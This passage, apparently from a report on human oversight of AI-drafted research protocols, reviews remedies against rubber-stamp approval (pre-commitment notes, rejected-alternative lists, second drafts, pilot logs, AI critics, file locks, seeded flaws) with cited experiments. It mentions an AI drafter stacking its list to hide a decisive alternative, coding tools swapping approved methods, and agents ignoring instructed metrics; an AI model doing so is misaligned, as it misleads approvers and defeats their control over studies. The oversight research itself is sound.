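There are several ways to stop approval from becoming a formality. Researchers have tried some of them on other tasks, such as choosing food or judging criminal cases, but nobody seems to have tested any on people who approve AI-written research protocols.

| Remedy | Main cost | Closest test |
|---|---|---|
| The approver writes down what she wants before reading the draft | A little of her time | Experiments on deciding before seeing AI advice, with mixed results |
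| The drafter lists the alternatives it rejected | A longer document | One experiment on questioning the assumptions in AI-written plans |
| A separate drafter writes a second protocol | Time to compare the two | None |
| The drafter discloses its pilot runs | Complete records | None, only a proposed template |
| A different AI model criticises the draft | Time to sort the objections | Experiments on AI models that check computer code |
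| Researchers lock the files | Extra work to correct mistakes | One study that used a lock, with no comparison |
| People write the metric and baseline | Expert time | None |

### Deciding before reading the draft

Before opening the draft, an approver can write down which metric and baseline she would use and what result would change her mind. Where her note and the draft differ, she can see that the AI made a choice. Psychologists use the term "cognitive forcing function" for a step like this that makes people think before they accept an answer.

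Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three such steps on 199 online workers. The workers had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates in photographs of meals. A simulated AI system identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time. Some workers saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others saw the suggestion only after making their own decision, waiting 30 seconds or clicking a button. The table shows what happened when the AI picked the wrong ingredient.

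| | Followed the AI | Chose correctly | Made a different mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestion shown immediately | 64% | 8% | 27% |
| One of the three forcing steps | 48% | 27% | 26% |
| No AI | Not applicable | 49% | Not reported |

The forcing steps helped, but people who used them still did much worse on these meals than people without AI. Across all meals, the steps made almost no difference (57% correct, compared with 56%), so people probably lost about as much by doubting good suggestions as they gained by doubting bad ones. The three steps also gave similar results, so the experiment doesn't show that deciding first works better than a short wait.

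Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, tested whether people judge more accurately before or after seeing an AI's verdict. They asked 150 people to judge three defendants from witness testimony, with help from a supposed AI system that was wrong about the last one. Of the people who judged that defendant before seeing the AI's verdict, 66.2% were right, compared with 36.8% of those who judged afterwards.

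The advantage mostly disappeared when the early judges saw the AI's verdict and could confirm or change it. Of these judges, 43.2% ended with the right answer, compared with 34.2% of the other group at the same step, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Only 10 of the 74 early judges adopted the AI's wrong verdict, while 32 chose "medium", halfway between the AI's verdict and the one the evidence supported. A second experiment, with 260 people and clearer testimony, again found no significant difference once both groups had seen the advice.

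People with medical training can also trust an AI's output over their first judgment. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists reread breast scans with an AI system's output. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason was that they trusted the AI more than their first reading. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study in which 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Three forcing steps failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations.

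These results suggest that an approver should not be able to revise her note after reading the draft without leaving a record. She could file the note with a date and explain in writing each difference between it and the draft that she accepts. Agudo and colleagues recommend that a third party examine disagreements between the person and the AI, which a colleague could do here. The software could also keep the draft locked until she has filed the note, since emailed reminders in the SPIRIT-PR trial had little effect on published protocols.

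Approvers may stick to their notes more in research than participants did in these experiments, because the AI could have been right about a defendant's guilt, whereas an approver's note partly records what she wants to find out, and the drafter has no special authority about that. The note's main weakness is that she can only write down what she already knows. If asked how she would measure spread, the scientist in the re-post example might have written "number of re-posts", but a newcomer to the field might have had no idea.

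### Listing the rejected alternatives

A drafter can instead supply choices the approver wouldn't think of. For each important part of the protocol, such as the metric and the baseline, it would name the main alternatives, explain why it rejected them and predict how each would change the result. In the re-post study, the approver would have seen the count of re-posts next to the threshold of 10.

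Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) ran the closest experiment, reported in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*. They asked 214 people to review AI-written plans for tasks such as analysing product reviews, and the resulting drafts. Three of the five plans had a planted error: a wrong step, a missing step or some irrelevant steps. Before giving a final verdict, one group picked a step and identified an assumption behind it, either from a list or in their own words. A second group said what would happen if the most important step changed or failed. A third group did both, and a control group did neither.

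The group that looked for assumptions missed the fewest errors and the what-if group missed the most, and the difference between these two groups was statistically significant. Neither differed significantly from the control group, so the experiment doesn't show that looking for assumptions is better than doing nothing. Participants rated the what-if questions as more helpful, which is a good reason not to judge a remedy by whether approvers like it.

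A further analysis that adjusted for differences between participants and tasks makes the result harder to interpret. In that analysis, people who looked for assumptions had less than half the control group's odds of judging a plan accurately, although their raw accuracy was higher. Plans with errors also appeared easier to judge than sound ones, whereas the raw figures showed the opposite. Both reversals would make sense if the analysis had predicted mistakes instead of correct answers, but Ghosh and colleagues don't say that it did.

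Lists also take effort to check. *AI Watchdog* summarises five experiments with 731 people in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than doing the task alone. A list of six alternatives, each with a calculation the approver can repeat, will therefore probably help more than ten pages of reasons.

The drafter also chooses which alternatives to list, so it could fill the list with ones nobody would want, such as a smaller sample or an outdated model, and leave out the one that would reverse the conclusion. Even an honest drafter may leave that one out, because it can't list an option it never considered. Its reasons may also be wrong. Agent Laboratory, for example, usually picked the first four benchmarks it saw, whatever they were.

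Fixed headings would make omissions easier to spot. One heading might require the drafter to name the reasonable baseline that would make the new method look worst. The approver could then pick one of the drafter's predictions at random and ask for a small test of it. If the drafter predicted that a different baseline would hardly matter, but the test shows that it halves the effect, the approver has good reason to distrust the drafter's other predictions.

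### Drafting a second protocol

The approver can also give the same question to another drafter who hasn't seen the first protocol. Where the two protocols differ, she learns that there was a choice. The second protocol also gives her another study she could run instead. In the agenda-setter model, a better fallback like this limits what a drafter can get approved.

Comparing drafts reveals alternatives only if the drafters make different choices. Suppose an AI system uses the untuned model as its baseline in 90% of its drafts on training methods. If its first draft does so, a second draft has a 10% chance of using a different baseline, and four more drafts have a 34% chance of including at least one that does (1 − 0.9⁴). If the system used the untuned baseline only half the time, a second draft would have a 50% chance of using a different one.

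Nobody seems to have tested whether giving approvers a second protocol improves their decisions. In the trading study, separate AI agents made different choices on important points, but they often copied highly rated reports after reading them, so agents drafting protocols should not see each other's work.

Two full protocols can be hard to compare because they might differ in fifty places, of which three matter. An AI system could produce a short table of the differences, but it would decide which ones the approver sees. Lining up the hypothesis, metric, baseline, sample, exclusions and decision rule under fixed headings would leave less to the AI's judgment. Agreement between the drafts is also easy to misread, since both may omit the same alternative. A human drafter from a different specialism might be more likely to write a draft that differs, but would cost far more.

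### Three remedies applied to one draft

The hypothetical study of deceptive answers shows how these remedies can expose different choices in a draft protocol. Under this draft, researchers would collect about 330 answers from each of two models, one trained and one untuned, and compare how many are deceptive. They would recommend the training if it cuts deception by at least 10%.

Suppose the approver writes a note beforehand asking for a count of deceptive answers, a comparison with a well-prompted model, and a drop of at least five percentage points. The drafter's list includes the well-prompted baseline, with a predicted cut of 8% instead of 40% and about 17,000 answers needed from each model. A second AI system writes a protocol that counts conversations containing any deception, but it also uses the untuned model as its baseline.

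| Choice in the draft | Approver's note | Drafter's list | Second protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned baseline | Exposed | Exposed | Missed |
| Counting answers instead of conversations | Missed | Missed | Exposed |
| Judging success by relative cuts | Exposed | Missed | Missed |
| Small sample, enough only for the easier comparison | Missed | Exposed | Missed |

This approver's decision depends on the baseline. Compared with the untuned model, the training lowers deception by 8 points per answer or 17 per conversation, and both reductions meet her five-point threshold. Compared with the well-prompted model, it lowers deception by only 1 point per answer or 3 per conversation, so it falls short on both metrics. The choice of metric therefore wouldn't change her decision, though it could matter to someone with a different threshold.

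With slightly different inputs, the same remedies would not have exposed the choice of baseline. If the approver had written "less deception than before the training" and the drafter had listed only other ways to count, all three documents would have used the untuned model as the baseline. Even in the more successful version, the remedies don't expose how the study decides whether an answer is deceptive, because the approver, the drafter and the second system all took that for granted.

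### Disclosing pilot runs

Vaccaro proposes a template for experiments on AI models. Researchers use it to report how many prompts they tried, which models they tested and whether early results shaped the hypotheses. They must also confirm that they haven't started collecting the main data.

The template still lets researchers change the design after a pilot, as long as they write the rule for the change beforehand. In one of Vaccaro's examples, they would lengthen the context by 500 tokens if the model got fewer than 20% of the pilot items right, and switch to harder items if it got more than 90% right. Researchers who want to claim that a result holds across several models must name all the models in advance and report the results for each, including any that contradict the claim.

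Ding and Feng (2026) changed their baseline after a pilot for *SlowLab*, which tested AI agents that ran a simulated greenhouse for a year and then recommended how to manage it. They had planned to use a standard optimisation program as the baseline. In a pilot on eight sites, that program earned €7.30 per square metre less than an ordinary grower's setting that required no experiments, so they replaced it with a stronger program that started from the grower's setting.

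In the main study, the three language models finished within about €1.30 of the grower's setting and €4.00 to €5.60 below the new baseline. The models might well have looked successful against the original baseline, but Ding and Feng never ran the original program on the main study's sites. They had a sensible reason for replacing it, and they report that they did not look at the language models' results when they decided. To interpret the gap, though, a reader needs to know that the baseline was replaced and that the new program had knowledge of greenhouses that the models didn't get.

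Vaccaro concedes that dishonest researchers can lie about their pilots but argues that records make lying riskier. When an AI drafts the protocol, the laboratory's software could log every run, so the approver wouldn't have to rely on the drafter's account. The log would still miss anything someone tried on another system. It could also become too long to read, so the approver would need a summary as well as the full record.

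Some researchers find it hard to see the benefit of preregistering an experiment that costs $1 and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro, who quotes this objection, replies that low cost makes it easier to keep trying designs until one works. Publishing the code lets others repeat the final experiment but doesn't reveal the abandoned ones. Her reply is convincing, but the template is still a proposal, and nobody has compared approvers who see pilot histories with approvers who don't.

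### Asking a different AI model to criticise the draft

A second AI model can list objections to a draft within minutes. After such criticism, Fujimura's research agent changed a comparison or measure in each of its five studies. But AI reviewers have scored AI-written plans much higher than human reviewers did, so a favourable review from a model is weak evidence that a plan is good. Specific objections are more useful, because the approver can check them.

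Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, tested how well AI models check claims they are given. They gave eleven model configurations pieces of code, some with a known security flaw and others with the flaw repaired. The models also received notes from an analysis tool. Some notes falsely described a missing safety check as present, and others falsely described an existing check as missing.

The false reassurances reduced detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points. False alarms never significantly reduced accuracy, because the models tended to look for the supposedly missing check and find it. If AI critics treat protocols the same way, they will more readily accept a false statement that the baseline received equal tuning than a false statement that it didn't. They may do worse with protocols, because the models could compare the notes with the code, while a protocol often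 contains no evidence about how much tuning a baseline received.

Telling the models to be sceptical did not reliably help. The most promising instruction raised accuracy by 18 points at first, but Liu and Gao could not reproduce the gain on new code. Checking each note in a separate request before the main review worked better. When the notes were falsely reassuring, this raised accuracy by 12 points for one model and by about half that for another, though the smaller gain could have been chance. An approver could likewise have the critic check each claim in a draft separately, starting with the reassuring ones.

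A small preliminary test by Liu and Gao suggests that checklists can make review less accurate. One model correctly judged 10 of 30 pairs of flawed and repaired code without help. When it received facts from an analysis tool as a checklist, it judged only five or six pairs correctly, because it called more of the code safe.

The critic also needs to catch flaws the approver misses, or it adds nothing. A critic from another company may have different weaknesses, but a laboratory would need to test this with flaws it planted itself.

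### Locking the files

Locking the files addresses changes made after approval. Ding and Feng recorded hashes of their code, settings and other files, and their software would not start the main run unless all 167 files matched their recorded hashes. An approver could also sign a hash, which would tie her approval to an exact version of the protocol and code.

The lock left out the preregistration documents. Ding and Feng uploaded these before the run but recorded their hashes afterwards. The upload history gives some evidence that the text hadn't changed, but the automatic check didn't cover it. This omission matters because the written plan may be all that an approver has read.

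An AI system often writes most of its code after a person has approved the plan. In one of Trehan and Chopra's failed projects, the coding tool replaced a tree search with a simpler method during the work. Locking the written plan would not have prevented this. The laboratory would also need to lock the code once it was ready, and someone would have to check that the code matched the plan.

Locking code also preserves any mistakes in it. Ding and Feng's locked code passed values in the wrong order to the baseline program and to a forecasting tool that the agents could use. Correcting the error raised the baseline's average from €31.10 to €33.62 per square metre. The gap between the baseline and one model, GLM-5.3 Flash, grew from €1.43, which could have been due to chance, to €3.99, which was very unlikely to be.

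Ding and Feng created a new lock, reran all 192 baseline campaigns and 26 affected language-model runs, and published both sets of results. This is a good way to correct a locked study, and it was quick because the greenhouse was a simulation. With real crops it would have taken another year. The case shows that locks can work as a technical control, but not that they improve the decision to approve a design, since a design with a badly chosen metric still has a valid hash.

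### Leaving the metric and baseline to people

The most direct remedy is for the approver to write the metric and baseline and let the AI system draft the rest, so that she knows these choices exist. This takes more expertise than approving a draft, and probably more time, which reduces the benefit of using an AI drafter.

Having people make the choices themselves doesn't guarantee good choices. In SlowLab, the researchers named a weak optimisation program as the comparison in their preregistered plan, and how weak it was became clear only in a pilot. An AI system could help by criticising the person's choices. Agudo and colleagues suggest this arrangement for decisions in general, where the person judges first and the AI gives a second opinion. They base the suggestion on their experiments but didn't test the arrangement.

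The AI system would still make choices that can change the result. In the deception study, a person could specify "the share of deceptive answers" but let the system decide what counts as deceptive. The approver would need to define the metric precisely and check that the code calculates it, since The AI Scientist often ignored the metrics in its instructions.

As a compromise, the AI system can propose one choice at a time in a form the person can edit. *AI Watchdog* cites a study in which breaking data-analysis tasks into editable goals and assumptions made it easier for people to check and steer the AI's work. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that people would choose better metrics for a new study.

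### Measuring whether approval is real

A laboratory can count how often approvers change drafts, but a low amendment rate can reflect either rubber-stamping or good drafts. Agudo and colleagues cite a report that officials in Catalonia disagree with RisCanvi, a system that estimates prisoners' risk of reoffending, only 3.2% of the time. Only 18% of the people RisCanvi classed as high risk went on to reoffend. Together, these figures suggest rubber-stamping but don't establish it, because the 18% doesn't cover prisoners classed as lower risk. If those prisoners make up most of the cases and RisCanvi is usually right about them, the officials could have good reason to agree most of the time.

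A protocol amendment rate is ambiguous in the same way. Suppose two laboratories each approve 100 AI-written drafts and make important changes to four. At the first, five drafts had serious flaws and the approver caught 80% of them. At the second, 40 drafts had serious flaws and the approver caught 10%. Both have an amendment rate of 4%, although the first has better drafts and more careful review.

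A high rate of changes can mislead too, if most of them are to wording. Counting only changes to the hypothesis, metric, baseline, sample, exclusions or decision rule would help. Even then, a low count may mean that reviewers found changes too much trouble to make. Workers in Beck and colleagues' study corrected fewer figures when they had to enter the right value themselves.

Review times can show that some protocols weren't read in full. At 240 words a minute, a 6,000-word protocol takes 25 minutes to read, so someone who approves it after three minutes can't have read it all. A long review time is weaker evidence of a careful review, because the approver may have left the document open while doing something else or spent the time correcting grammar. If a laboratory sets a minimum time, approvers can wait until it has passed without reading the protocol.

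Seeding drafts with known flaws measures more directly what an approver notices. Suppose a laboratory plants 20 flaws and the approver catches 6, or 30%. The 95% confidence interval for her catch rate runs from about 12% to 54%, so she may miss nearly nine flaws in ten or fewer than half. Catching 30 of 100 would narrow the interval to about 21% to 40%.

This calculation treats the flaws as independent and equally hard to find. Twenty flaws spread over four drafts provide less information than one flaw in each of 20 drafts, because being tired during one review could affect her chance of catching five of them. The average may also hide a large difference between kinds of flaw. If half of the 20 were visible errors, such as a contradiction in the sampling plan, and half were missing alternatives, such as a better baseline, she might catch six visible errors and no missing alternatives. Her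 rate for the alternatives would then be 0 out of 10, with an interval of 0% to 31%, so she might have little control over the design despite being good at catching errors in the text.

The catch rate also helps interpret the amendment rate. If the reviewer found serious flaws in four of 100 real drafts and catches 30% of such flaws, about 13 drafts probably had one. Given the uncertainty in her catch rate alone, the number could be anywhere from about 7 to 33. The estimate also assumes that real flaws are as easy to find as planted ones. They may be harder to find, because whoever plants a flaw already knows what it is.

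The laboratory also needs to include sound drafts in the test, since an approver who objected to everything would catch every flaw. It has to withdraw the flawed drafts before anyone runs them. Approvers may check more carefully than usual if they know they are being tested, so it is better to tell them that tests happen but not when. A small group that approves only 20 protocols a year can't plant many flaws without annoying people, and may need to pool its results with other groups to have enough data to draw conclusions.
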